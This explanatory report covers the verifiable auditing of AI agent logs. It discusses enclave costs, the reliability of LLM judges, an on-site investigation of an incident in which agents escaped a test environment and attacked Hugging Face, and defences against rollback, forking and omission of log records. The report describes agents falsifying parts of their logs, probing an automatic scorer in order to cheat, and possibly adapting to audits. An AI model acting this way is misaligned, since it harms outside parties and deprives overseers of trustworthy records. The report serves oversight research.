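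Attestation and encrypted sessions add some overhead. *OpenPcc* (2026) describes an open-source system for running language models on Intel TDX and an H100, and measures the system's overhead separately from the hardware's. With the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, the system's software added less than 10% to the GPU's computing time for each request. Attestation took longer, but only a few milliseconds per request when the system stored and reused the signed evidence. A log audit would need fresh evidence at the start, but would then run for hours on the same enclave, so the attestation time would hardly matter.

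Cryptographic alternatives to enclaves are still much slower. *OpenPcc* cites about 0.2 tokens per second for THOR, which runs a language model on a GPU under homomorphic encryption. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) puts cryptographic methods for generative models at hundreds of seconds per token. Even the Nitro prototype, at 1.84 tokens per second, was faster than either.

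### What it would cost to read a million sessions

These figures allow a rough estimate for the January log, with its 1,000,000 sessions. If the judge reads every session once, the cost is:

cost = N × (t_in × p_in + t_out × p_out)

Here N is the number of sessions, t_in and t_out are the tokens the judge reads and writes per session, and p_in and p_out are the prices per token. Phala, a company that sells private access to language models, listed GLM-5 in June 2026 at $1.20 per million tokens read and $3.50 per million written. The assumed session length is 10,000 tokens, or about 40,000 characters of English, including the judge's instructions. The judge is assumed to write 200 tokens, enough for a short justification and a verdict. For a million sessions, reading then costs $12,000 and writing $700.

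| Assumption | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| 10,000 tokens per session | $12,700 |
| 100,000 tokens per session | $120,700 |
| 10,000 tokens, each session read three times | $38,100 |
| 10,000 tokens, after ordinary code has selected 1% of sessions | $127 |

Phala runs at least some of its models in attested enclaves. If its price for GLM-5 does not include the enclave, a 6.7% slowdown would add about $850 to the first estimate. Session length therefore affects the cost much more than the enclave does. Agents that write software or browse the web can easily produce logs longer than 10,000 tokens, since every file or page they open may be recorded.

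A GPU is essential at this scale. At the Nitro prototype's prices and speeds, writing 200 million tokens of verdicts would cost $11,600 and take one machine almost three and a half years, excluding the cost and time of reading 10 billion tokens of input.

The estimate leaves out engineers, lawyers and log preparation, which would probably cost more than the computing. A company that runs a million agent sessions a month can afford this, but its auditor might not be able to. *AViD Workshop 2026*, an event report by the research organisation FAR.AI, notes that outside evaluators often have very limited resources. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that AI developers pay for the enclaves. The same arrangement seems reasonable for log holders, as long as whoever pays does not also choose the judge.

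### How often the judge is right

Rowstron ran the most detailed test of a judge that searches private data and answers an outsider's questions. He emulated both the TEE and its attestation because his computer's AMD Ryzen processor lacked the necessary feature. The judge was Gemini 3 Pro Preview, a commercial model that received the material over the internet. The experiment therefore tested the judge and the sequence of messages, but not the confidentiality of the data.

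The audits covered 21 public code repositories that accompany computer science papers. For each one, a second AI agent played the outside party. It split five broad questions into smaller true-or-false questions for the judge, then summarized the answers. Auditing one repository took 20 to 85 minutes, with an average of 56. The judge made 204 to 1,046 data requests per audit, and running the language model took up nearly all the time.

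Two of the questions were whether the code implements the paper and whether there is good evidence that the paper's results come from the code. With the correct paper, 37 of the 42 answers were "yes". Rowstron looked at the other five and found them justified. He then gave the questioning agent a randomly chosen wrong paper for each repository, and all 42 answers were "no".

The remaining three questions were about the code alone: whether it seems complete and tested, whether it is of production or prototype quality, and whether its cryptography is correct. The code had not changed, so the answers should have stayed the same, but 18 of the 63 (29%) changed. Rowstron describes this as less than 20% of the answers, which is true only if all five questions are counted (18 of 105, or 17%). The answers about cryptography changed most often, for 8 of the 21 repositories, and four of those changed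 from "no" to "yes".

Rowstron considers most of the changed answers borderline cases and suggests having the system report probabilities instead of one-word answers. As a control, he gave Gemini CLI, a coding tool, full access to the same material. Its answers matched all of the audit's answers to the first two questions and differed from 11 of the other 63. The matches are weak evidence that the audit was correct, because Gemini CLI used a model from the same family, which could make the same mistakes. In one case where they differed, the audit had classified a repository as complete, but Gemini CLI reported that its source files were empty shells. The same audit had correctly found that this code did not implement the paper. The judge keeps no memory between questions, so it could not detect the contradiction.

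The January question is more like the first two, because it has a definite answer. But a random wrong paper is an easy test, and 42 correct answers are too few for a million sessions. If a judge makes no errors in n independent tests, its true error rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. For n = 42, that limit is about 7%, which would allow up to about 70,000 wrong verdicts across January's million sessions. To show that the judge raises a false alarm in fewer than 0.1% of innocent sessions, the auditor would need to test it on about 3,000 innocent sessions with no errors.

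The auditor would also need test sessions with known violations, to find out how many the judge misses. Both sides could agree on these sessions in advance, and the enclave could mix them in with the real ones and run them all with the same model, instructions and settings. The signed result would then include the error rate. But invented sessions tend to be cleaner than real ones, so the measured rate would probably be somewhat too low.

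### Log text that influences the judge

Text in a log can mislead the judge even if the log holder has planted no instructions there. If an agent wrongly noted that a manager had approved a transfer, the judge might believe the note. Rowstron thinks it isn't feasible to keep manipulative text away from the judge, because the judge has to read the raw files.

Such text can do more damage than random error. A judge that independently missed each violation with a probability of 10% would almost certainly find at least one of the 12 sessions in the January log, but it might miss all 12 if they contained the same misleading passage.

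Several measures can reduce the risk, though none removes it. Ordinary code can first settle whatever the fixed fields show, since misleading text does not affect it. The test sessions can include some with misleading text, so that the auditor learns how much it affects the judge. Models from different developers can read the same session, and any disagreement can go to closer review. This works only if the models have different weaknesses, which is not guaranteed.

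Duddu and He address the related danger that a model in an enclave reveals private input in its answers. They train the model to resist hostile queries and add a monitor that rewrites answers containing sensitive information. The model's performance on other tasks fell by less than 6 percentage points. These defences protect the log holder's data but may not protect the verdict.

### Tests on real agent logs

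No publication described here reports a run on real agent logs. Duddu and He used test datasets, Rowstron used code, and the other groups ran benchmarks and prompts. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a proposal to let auditors see a model's internal signals, calls confidential computing hardware ready for production but says that its own evaluation layer still needs to be built and tested. An equivalent layer for log audits also still needs to be built and tested.

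MedPerf, an MLCommons platform that Trask, Messing and colleagues mention, tests medical AI models on private data while the data stays with the institution that holds it. It is a partial precedent because those institutions, unlike a log holder, are not under audit.

A first trial on real logs could measure how long sessions are, how many records the query program cannot read, and how many working hours the two sides need to agree on a query, none of which the existing trials measure. The log holder would have to lend a month of records in which people had already identified the violations, because otherwise nobody could tell whether the judge had missed any.

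## An audit of agent logs by people on site

The best-documented outside audit of real agent logs took place in the summer of 2026 and did not use an enclave. In July, OpenAI was testing AI agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks, when many of them got out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then let three outside researchers study the logs on its premises. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra came from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities. Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research worked under contract to METR. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their methods and findings.

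### Six days at OpenAI

The researchers planned to stay for two days, from the evening of 29 July to the evening of 31 July. OpenAI invited them back for 5–6 August and 15–16 August, for a total of six days. OpenAI set the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the logs the researchers saw dated from 7 July or later.

The two sides agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the benchmark had contributed to their behaviour. OpenAI asked to include the last question. METR took no payment, but the researchers used about $400,000 worth of free API credits for OpenAI's models.

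The researchers worked from a copy of an improvised message board the agents had used to communicate, containing more than 70,000 messages and files, and from about 1,300 agent logs, including the models' raw reasoning. They concluded that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 of them had joined the attack.

The researchers needed three visits to obtain a nearly complete set of logs. OpenAI first supplied about 80 and then about 200 more, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out how much was missing, the researchers took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the researchers could match only three of those to an agent. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and estimated that the logs covered roughly 30% of the activity.

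For the third visit, OpenAI selected logs with a simple search for agents that had used the board. The researchers could now trace all but one of 100 messages to an agent in the set. They estimate that these agents produced well over 95% of the board's activity, although one failure in 100 is also compatible with a share of about 95%. Some logs had gaps, so the set contained a bit over 90% of the activity. The researchers could check this only because OpenAI had two separate records of the same events.

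### A model as the main reader

Many of the logs ran to millions of tokens, far more than three people could read in six days. The researchers therefore gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's publicly available models. They ran twelve "sweeps" of the full set. In each, the model searched for one kind of behaviour and listed relevant entries with an explanation and a rating from 1 to 5. AI agents running on the same model then wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis of the results, which the researchers could check only in part.

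The credits come to about $300 per log, while the earlier estimate for the January log was just over one cent per session. The July logs were often hundreds of times longer than the 10,000 tokens that estimate assumed, and the models read them repeatedly. An auditor who budgets for an average session could therefore run out of money if some agents work for days.

Wijk and colleagues describe the model as an unreliable analyst. It left out a lot of data when drafting a figure and reported nonexistent differences between two sets of logs. It also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose log it was reading. In one case, an agent had proposed a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent description, and the model's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. About 5% of the agents in the attack also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, and the researchers are not confident they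 would have noticed if the model had lied to them. An LLM judge in an enclave could fail in the same ways.

The agents had also falsified parts of roughly 7% of the logs, although all the cases the researchers found were small. An honest log holder can therefore unknowingly commit to false records.

### Limits on access and publication

The researchers could not run the unreleased research model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that its own researchers could not access it either. The audit's researchers had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure and had to request each dataset. The logs did not record when individual actions happened, so they had to reconstruct the times from clock readings that appeared in the agents' work.

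The agreement also excluded questions about whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, and what the agents did to OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

OpenAI allowed the researchers to describe the general scope and terms of their work, but could redact any other non-public information. Their private report contained more than 100 excerpts from the models' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, and the researchers paraphrased some of the others. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise.

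Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticises the short time on site and the heavy reliance on AI analysis. Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) points out that OpenAI's own report, published the same day, omits the exact prompt the company gave the agents. The researchers acknowledge they knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future. They say this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

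The auditors did have some leverage. After the first visit, they offered to publish using the data they had, provided they could state clearly how incomplete it was. OpenAI accepted at first, but collected the larger set after they wrote in the next draft that important events might be missing. An auditor who receives only a signed "false" from an enclave has no comparable way to press for better data, unless the contract requires the result to include a measure of completeness.

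### What a fixed query could have found

An auditor could have written some of the questions behind these findings before any incident. One sweep for agents that tried to warn a human found none, though between three and six briefly considered it. An LLM judge in an enclave could run this check every month and release only the count. Once people knew about the message board and the attack, fixed queries could also have counted the agents that used the board and, less reliably, those that joined the attack.

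The January query might have missed the attack, even though it looks for data sent to unapproved servers. The agents had found a way to reach the internet through an internal service that OpenAI provided for installing software. If the log recorded only the first destination, it would have shown an approved address.

The agents' motive was harder to establish. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, written before the researchers' report, gives the goal as stealing test solutions. The researchers found that the agents could already produce the answers and were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they believed it would reject answers obtained by cheating. A query that checked only whether agents had looked for test material on Hugging Face could have returned "true" and seemed to confirm the wrong explanation.

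Open-ended reading also led the researchers to correct their queries. Their first sweep for deception missed the falsified entries. They noticed these while following up its results, and only then wrote a sweep for tampering, which still missed several cases. A sweep for deleted messages happened to reveal a communication channel that the sweep for such channels had missed. The researchers found it because the model returned excerpts and explanations. If an enclave had released only the answer "no messages deleted", the auditor would not have learned about the channel.

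The researchers also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI staff members, who helped them understand how the company had put the datasets together. One mentioned that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they followed requests on the board. No query over the July logs would have revealed this training unless an agent had mentioned it.

To learn whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, researchers need reruns, which put the same model in altered situations. The agreement excluded this question, and the researchers could not have answered it without the main model anyway.

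### The access a full investigation needs

METR had set out its requirements for such investigations in July. According to The Decoder, it expects a full one to take weeks or months. The access it asks for goes well beyond what the researchers received, and an enclave could provide only part of it:

| Access METR asks for | In the August investigation | In an enclave |
|---|---|---|
| Running all the models involved | GPT-5.6 Sol only | Possible if the company loads the weights |
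| Complete logs, or the environments needed to reconstruct events | A bit over 90% of the board's activity | Possible for logs |
| Interviews with staff | Nine researchers | Not possible |
| Running classifiers over training data | Outside the scope | Well suited |
| Retraining without parts of the data, to see their effect | Outside the scope | Impractical for a large model |

The classifiers in METR's list are language models with a written instruction, much like the LLM judge. Once somebody knows what to look for, the classifiers could show, for instance, how often similar incidents had occurred during training. Companies guard their training data closely, so sending the query to the data may be most useful here.

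### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator is an outside researcher who works inside an AI company for weeks or months, ideally with an employee's access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit such evaluators.

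The terms have varied since then. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported on 16 October that METR's researchers would get employee-level access to Anthropic's internal systems. OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes an earlier pilot at OpenAI, to which METR and Redwood each sent one researcher from 21 July to 11 August. Both had escorts and used company devices that never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. The evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

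OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced agreements with four organisations. METR's agreement gives it the most direct access to agent logs. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's terms at length. Under those terms, METR may examine training and test runs and monitoring records from the company's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and reward. Within that run, METR can set its own priorities and revise its searches as it goes.

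Apollo Research, another of the four, is sending six people for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from staff conversations only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to explain such limits in public as an essential part of the agreement.

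Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but thinks it falls well short of the "employee-level access" that OpenAI's chief executive had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, makes a similar complaint in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She says that no assessor can read the company's internal chat and that only two seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for such work and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

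Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites people familiar with the talks who said Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control over evaluators' reports in early October. Anthropic responded that evaluators it already knows decide what to publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI denied seeking approval over full reports and said it redacts confidential information.

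Even with generous access, auditors still have a large volume of material to review. METR has six researchers at Anthropic, and a security consultant quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with it.

### Repeating the evaluator's questions in an enclave

One proposal is to divide the work between the embedded evaluator and an enclave. The evaluator reads logs freely, talks to staff and works out which questions matter. Both sides then turn these questions into agreed queries. After the evaluator has left, the enclave runs the queries on new logs every month. *Auditor in a box*, with its signed plan, would fit this second stage.

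At the shop with the refund agents, an evaluator might find that managers often approve large payments in a chat instead of the approval system. She could write a query that checks both places and test it on real sessions in which she had found violations. Those sessions would also supply the labelled examples that the existing prototypes lack. On site, she could also check whether every agent's runs reach the log, which is impossible to check from inside the enclave.

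*Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (Apollo Research, 2026) lists four claims that a developer should be able to make. One is that its models never attempted to subvert their developers' controls during internal use. An auditor could make this a recurring question by running a monthly query that counts suspected attempts. Supporting the claim that there were none would require nearly complete logs and a judge that misses very few attempts, and the August investigation had trouble with both.

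Fixed queries also go out of date. Agents change with each new model, and they may adapt to the audit just as a company could. In July, agents tampered with their logs because they expected an automatic scorer to read them, although OpenAI was not using one. A company that trained its agents on the results of a monthly audit could teach them to produce logs that pass. The evaluator would therefore need to return regularly, read a random sample of logs without a fixed question, and replace some of the queries. A sudden rise or fall in the monthly count would be a reason to return sooner.

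## Old, missing and repeated log records

The researchers who visited OpenAI in the summer of 2026 discovered that their first logs were incomplete by comparing them with the agents' message board. An enclave has no second record to compare against. It processes whatever records the host delivers, and after a restart it continues from whatever stored data the host returns. If the host of the January log holds back the 12 sessions with forbidden transfers, the enclave correctly runs the agreed query on the other 999,988 sessions and returns the wrong answer, "false", with a genuine quote and signature.

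### Five ways to present a false history

- Rollback. The host gives the enclave an old but genuine version of its stored data. Suppose an enclave takes in the log as it grows and saves a running hash to disk every night. On 20 January, the host switches the machine off, restores the disk of 10 January and enters edited records for the days since. The enclave continues from the old hash and reports no error.
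- Replay. The host sends an old genuine message or record again. It could answer the January query with December's signed "false". It could also delete the 12 sessions and enter 12 harmless ones twice, so that the total is still 1,000,000.
- Truncation. The host leaves out the end of the log. If the 12 sessions all took place on the evening of 31 January, it could simply stop delivering records at 6 p.m.
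- Forking. The host starts two copies of the same enclave and gives them different histories. One copy takes in every session and answers the company's own staff, while the other never receives the 12 and answers the auditor.
- Omission at the source. Nobody records the session to begin with, for instance because the company ran the agent on a machine without logging software.

*Memoir* (Parno, Lorch and colleagues, 2011) distinguishes rollback from replay. In a replay, the recipient gets an old message but can recognise the repetition because its state is up to date. In a rollback, the recipient's state is out of date too.

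### Hash chains and Merkle trees

A log can link its records in a hash chain, as Rowstron's protocol does with its messages. If somebody deletes, changes or swaps records in the middle, all later hashes change. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, tested how much tampering this reveals. They built a prototype that records an agent's tool calls, generated logs of 10,000 events and tampered with them at ten positions, including the last two. The table gives the number of positions at which the prototype noticed:

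| Tampering | Hash chain | With Merkle trees added | With published hashes added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed event | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Deleted event | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Swapped events | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Fork | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The hash chain alone did not detect changes to the last event, because no later hash depends on it. A host that truncates the log removes records from this unprotected end. Each branch of a fork is internally consistent, so the prototype detected forks only by comparing them with hashes it had published earlier.

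The results cover only ten positions, but more trials would hardly change them because they follow from the mathematics. What the auditor already has matters more, because a hash chain contains no secret. A log holder can delete a record and recompute all the later hashes, and the auditor can detect this only by comparing the new chain with one of the original hashes it replaced.

A Merkle tree lets the auditor make such comparisons with little data and computation. The log holder hashes every record, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single hash, the root, remains. A tree for 1,000,000 records has 20 levels, since 2^20 is 1,048,576. To give an inclusion proof, which shows that a particular session is in the log, the log holder supplies the session and about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. The auditor combines the session's hash with the first of these, the result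 with the next, and so on, and checks that the final value equals the root.

A consistency proof shows that the log holder has only added to the log. Suppose the auditor received one root on 15 January, when the log had 480,000 sessions, and another on 31 January. The log holder supplies about 20 hashes of parts of the tree, and the auditor uses them to recompute both roots. If the log holder had changed or removed any of the first 480,000 sessions after 15 January, it could not supply hashes that reproduce both roots.

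A query that reads the whole log needs no inclusion or consistency proofs, because the enclave can recompute the root itself. Inclusion proofs help an LLM judge that opens only a few sessions, and consistency proofs let the auditor check each new root without seeing any records. But neither kind of proof can show that a session is missing from the tree.

### Closing counts and early commitments

To detect truncation, the auditor has to know where the log should end. The log holder can show this by signing closing counts. Each session ends with a record that gives its number of steps, and each day ends with a signed statement of the number of sessions, the sessions still running and the root. The enclave counts what it receives and stops if its counts don't match the signed ones, if a finished session has no closing record or if a session number appears twice.

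The count also distinguishes logs of different lengths that can have the same root in some Merkle trees. When the number of records is not a power of two, the Agent Flight Recorder repeats the last one to fill the tree, so the records a, b, c can have the same root as a, b, c, c. The prototype also gives each event a sequence number, which exposes the repetition.

None of this helps if the log holder can write the statement later. In Rowstron's protocol, the log holder computes the corpus hash only when the audit starts, so it could delete the 12 sessions on 1 February, hash the remaining files on 2 February and pass the audit. This is less of a problem for source code, Rowstron's test case, because the auditor wants to know what the code does now rather than what happened in the past, which is what an auditor needs from a log.

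In Bicakci's design for grant applications, the agency hashes each proposal when it arrives, before the enclave processes it. Applicants can recompute the hash from their own copies. Nobody outside the company has a copy of most agent logs, so the auditor needs the company's hashes early.

The Agent Flight Recorder publishes its hashes automatically. It groups events into batches of, say, 100 and computes a Merkle root M_t for each batch. It then links each batch to the one before:

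R_t = H(M_t ‖ R_{t-1})

It writes only R_t and a link to the previous value to a public blockchain, a shared register that no single party controls. If somebody later deleted a whole batch, the next value's link would no longer match the value before it. Recording a log's state in an outside register is called external anchoring.

The cost of anchoring depends mainly on the blockchain. If each January session produced 20 events, there would be 20 million events in 200,000 batches. At the fees Bindschaedler and colleagues assume, anchoring the batches would cost about $460 on a low-cost network built on top of Ethereum and about $1.4 million on Ethereum itself. The prototype took about 48 microseconds to record an event, compared with 20 for an ordinary log, but the difference is tiny compared with the time a tool call takes.

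A blockchain is useful when the parties to a dispute did not agree beforehand on someone to keep their hashes. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that a timestamping service or a transparency log may be the better choice when the auditor is known in advance. A log audit normally has a known auditor, so the log holder can simply send it a 32-byte hash every minute. Bindschaedler and colleagues also warn that an operator may deliberately delay its hashes, so somebody has to watch for late ones.

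Their threat model is an attacker who takes over the machine at some point, and the anchored hashes protect everything the machine recorded before then. But in a log audit, the company might be dishonest from the first day. At 20 million events a month, a batch of 100 fills in about 13 seconds. That is too little time for a manager to decide what to delete, but a program could check each destination and drop forbidden sessions before the recorder hashes them.

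### Nonces and counters

The nonce lets the auditor recognize December's "false" as a replay, but it doesn't show that a new run uses current data. The auditor can therefore also send the expected root and have the enclave compare it with the log. This is the easiest protection against rollback for a monthly audit, because the enclave doesn't need to store any data of its own.

Some enclaves have to keep data across restarts, such as sessions recorded over a month or a count of the auditor's questions. The usual protection against loading an older copy of that data is a monotonic counter, a hardware register that can go up but never down. Whenever the enclave saves its state, it raises the counter and stores the new value with the state. After a restart, it compares the stored value with the register and rejects the state if the stored value is lower.

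Parno and colleagues point out that, with this method, a crash can make the stored state permanently unusable. If the power fails after the enclave has raised the counter but before the new state reaches the disk, no stored state will ever match the counter again. Their own design, which they support with machine-checked proofs, keeps a hash of all past requests in protected memory. After a crash, the host can repeat the last request but cannot substitute another. The program must be deterministic (the same input always gives the same output) so that repeating a request reveals nothing new. An LLM judge would meet this requirement only if its random choices came from a stored seed and its GPU arithmetic gave identical results every time, which ordinary serving software does not guarantee.

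Hardware counters are also slow and wear out. Parno and colleagues used the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip found in many computers. Its specification requires the chip to support only one counter increment every five seconds. Its protected memory survives about 100,000 writes, so one write per second would wear it out in less than 28 hours. Their optimised design writes to this memory only twice per boot, but it needs a backup power supply.

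For SGX, *CRISP* (2024) gives a counter lifetime of 1.05 million increments. Recording the January sessions one at a time would have used up about 95% of that. At the 60 milliseconds per increment measured in *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* (2017), it would also have taken almost 17 hours. *Trust Management as a Service* (2020) reduces the load by keeping the latest hashes of many applications in one database and using the hardware counter only for that database. *The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications* (Briongos, Karame and colleagues, 2026) reports that hardware counters are not available for SGX in the cloud, so cloud customers cannot use this method.

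### Spreading the memory over several machines

If one machine cannot keep a reliable counter, several machines can do it together. In ROTE, a system from 2017, a group of enclaves on different machines keeps the counters in memory, and an application that restarts can recover its latest value from the group. According to *ReplicaTEE* (2018), the group is fixed and an administrator must set it up beforehand. *Trust Management as a Service* describes ROTE's protection as less robust than that of hardware counters. A log holder that owned every machine in the group could restart them all at once, and none would still have the latest value in memory.

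A confidential virtual machine, like the one in the January audit, has a whole disk to protect. In *ROLLBACCINE*, Chu, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) explain that encryption and integrity checks are not enough, because the host can restore old data together with its old check values. While the machine is running, the software can detect this using values held in protected memory. A restart clears that memory, so the software can no longer distinguish a rollback from an ordinary crash.

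The system copies everything the virtual machine writes to disk to other machines. When an application marks a write as one that must survive a crash, the system waits for the copy to finish. It makes the other copies in the background. Applications need no changes. Nimble, a 2023 system, performs about as well, but developers have to adapt each application to specify what Nimble should protect.

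The reported costs vary widely, partly because the systems protect different things. The figures for SGX and ROTE come from *CRISP*:

| System | Reported cost | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| SGX hardware counters | 60 to 250 ms per operation | Hardware that SGX lacks in the cloud |
| Memoir | 76 ms per request | A TPM and a deterministic program |
| ROTE, four servers | 1 to about 15 ms per operation | An administrator who sets up the group honestly |
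| Rollbaccine | Up to 19%; in a test with constant forced disk writes, 71% in throughput | Machines that the attacker does not control |

Chu and colleagues distinguish between two levels of protection. The application can recover the lost data and continue if the attacker controls only some of the machines. If the attacker controls all of them, it can only detect the problem and stop. A log holder that hosts everything itself controls all the machines, and it may want the audit to stop. They suggest spreading the machines over several cloud companies. In an audit, the auditor could choose who hosts one of the machines.

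A well-timed crash can also remove a record without any rollback. The host could cut the power after an agent has sent data out but before the record reaches the disk. The recorder should therefore save the intended tool call before it goes out and add the outcome afterwards. The auditor could then see from an entry without an outcome that something had interrupted the session.

Companies also restore old data for good reasons, such as disk corruption or a faulty update, and strict rollback protection would block these restorations. *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (Burke, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework that allows a restoration if an agreed policy authorises it, and makes the restoration auditable. For an agent log, the policy could require the company to keep the replaced version, so that the auditor can compare it with the restored one.

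### Two enclaves with the same measurement

Counters protect an enclave against rollback when it restarts, but they do not prevent the host from running two copies at once. *No Forking Way* (Briongos and Soriente, 2023) examined 72 SGX applications and found that an attacker could fork 14 of them by starting a second copy. Three of the 14 used monotonic counters. Both copies start from the same up-to-date state, so both pass the counter check, and the host then divides the inputs between them.

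Earlier researchers had found a rollback flaw in BI-SGX, a production-ready application, and proposed adding a counter. Briongos and Soriente forked the version with the counter too. Databases and similar stores were the most vulnerable group, with 9 of 14 open to this attack. A log store is also a database, and the host could show the auditor one version of it and everyone else another.

Intel acknowledges that SGX cannot distinguish two enclaves running the same code on the same machine, so Briongos and Soriente built CloneBuster to let an enclave detect its own copies. Each copy repeatedly fills the same part of the processor's cache, a small fast memory shared by all programs on the chip, and measures how quickly it can read its data back. If a second copy is active, it keeps displacing the first one's data, which slows the reads. CloneBuster reached an F1 score of up to 0.999, where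 1 would mean no missed copies and no false alarms, and slowed applications by at most 4%. It only looks for copies on the same machine, so it would not find a second recorder on another server.

People who rely on the same enclave can also detect a fork by comparing the hashes they have received. In the Lightweight Collective Memory system from 2017, the clients do this. The system was 96 to 2,063 times as fast as an emulated hardware counter, but it may detect an attack only after a delay. The auditor, a regulator and a few large customers could do the same by exchanging and comparing the roots they receive each night.

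In the January protocol, the enclave's fresh key pair prevents the host from swapping in another copy during an audit. But a host that has the image can still privately run the query in several copies, each with a different version of the log, and connect the auditor to the one that returns "false". This works only if the auditor has no earlier root to compare, because an earlier root matches only one version.

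### How many missing sessions a sample would reveal

Early commitments fix whatever the company chose to record. To find out what it left out, the auditor needs records from another source. Suppose the company rents its language model from an outside provider that has its own list of all the sessions. The auditor picks n sessions at random from the provider's list and checks whether each one is in the log. If a share f is missing, the chance of finding at least one gap is:

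P = 1 − (1 − f)^n

The sample has to come from the provider's list. A sample from the log itself would contain only sessions that are there.

| Missing from the log | Chance of finding a gap with 300 checks | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 sessions (1%) | 95% | about 300 |
| 1,000 sessions (0.1%) | 26% | about 3,000 |
| The 12 forbidden sessions | 0.4% | about 221,000 |

A sample of 300 is therefore a good test for careless logging but almost useless against a company that removes only the incriminating sessions. To find those sessions, the auditor should use a program to compare the complete lists, which is easy if both lists use the same session numbers. If a person has to examine each case, a targeted sample works better. For example, if 2,000 sessions on the provider's list contained a request to contact an unapproved server, including the 12, checking 300 of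 those 2,000 at random would have about an 86% chance of finding at least one of the 12.

The log holder does not have to reveal much for these checks. The Agent Flight Recorder encrypts each event with a separate key, so the log holder can hand over the keys for the sampled events and keep the rest secret. The auditor then verifies that each sampled event was part of a published batch.

Crashes and software faults can also cause gaps. If they lose 0.1% of sessions, 1,000 will be missing every month, and a company could hide the 12 among them. The auditor would have to agree on a maximum loss rate beforehand and ask for an explanation of each gap, at least where the outside records show that data left the company.

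### Records from outside the log

A network tap is a device that copies the traffic on a connection. If the auditor owns a tap where the agents' network joins the internet, the auditor can identify every connection to an address outside the approved list, and the log must account for each one. Because the tap does not depend on the company's logging software, it can also reveal agents that the company never logged.

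Most traffic is encrypted, however, and for that traffic the tap records only addresses, times and amounts of data. A single address can belong to thousands of websites, some approved and some not. The tap also misses agents that run in another building or on rented servers. Its position also matters, because a tap inside OpenAI's network could have shown the July agents contacting only a permitted internal service.

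Receipts from tool providers contain more detail. A payment company could sign a statement for each transfer with the time, the amount and a hash of the request, and the auditor could look for the matching log record. Bindschaedler and colleagues mention ProofTrail, a project that provides Merkle proofs for such receipts. These receipts would be a strong check for the shop with the refund agents, because every refund goes through the payment company.

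Receipts would do little to answer the January question, because the operator of an unapproved server has no reason to send the auditor one and may be the party that wanted the data. Receipts also leave out tools that the company runs itself. The model provider is a better source, since an agent can do nothing without calling a model, but a company that runs an open-weight model on its own GPUs has no outside provider.

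External anchoring does not reveal events that were never recorded. Bindschaedler and colleagues state that completeness is not a goal of their recorder, which protects the events it receives but cannot verify that it receives all of them. A company could also run a second recorder, or none, for the agents it wants to hide. Their recorder also deliberately omits the model's reasoning, so an LLM judge that needs it would have to get it from records that the anchored hashes do not cover.

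One proposal for future work is to put the gateway through which agents call their tools inside an enclave. The auditor could then verify that the gateway runs unmodified software that records every call. Leaving calls out of the log would be much harder if only the gateway had the credentials for the tools, because an agent that bypassed it could not log in to the payment system or the customer database. An agent could still bypass the gateway if it had other credentials or sent data to a server that requires no login, unless the network blocked every other route.

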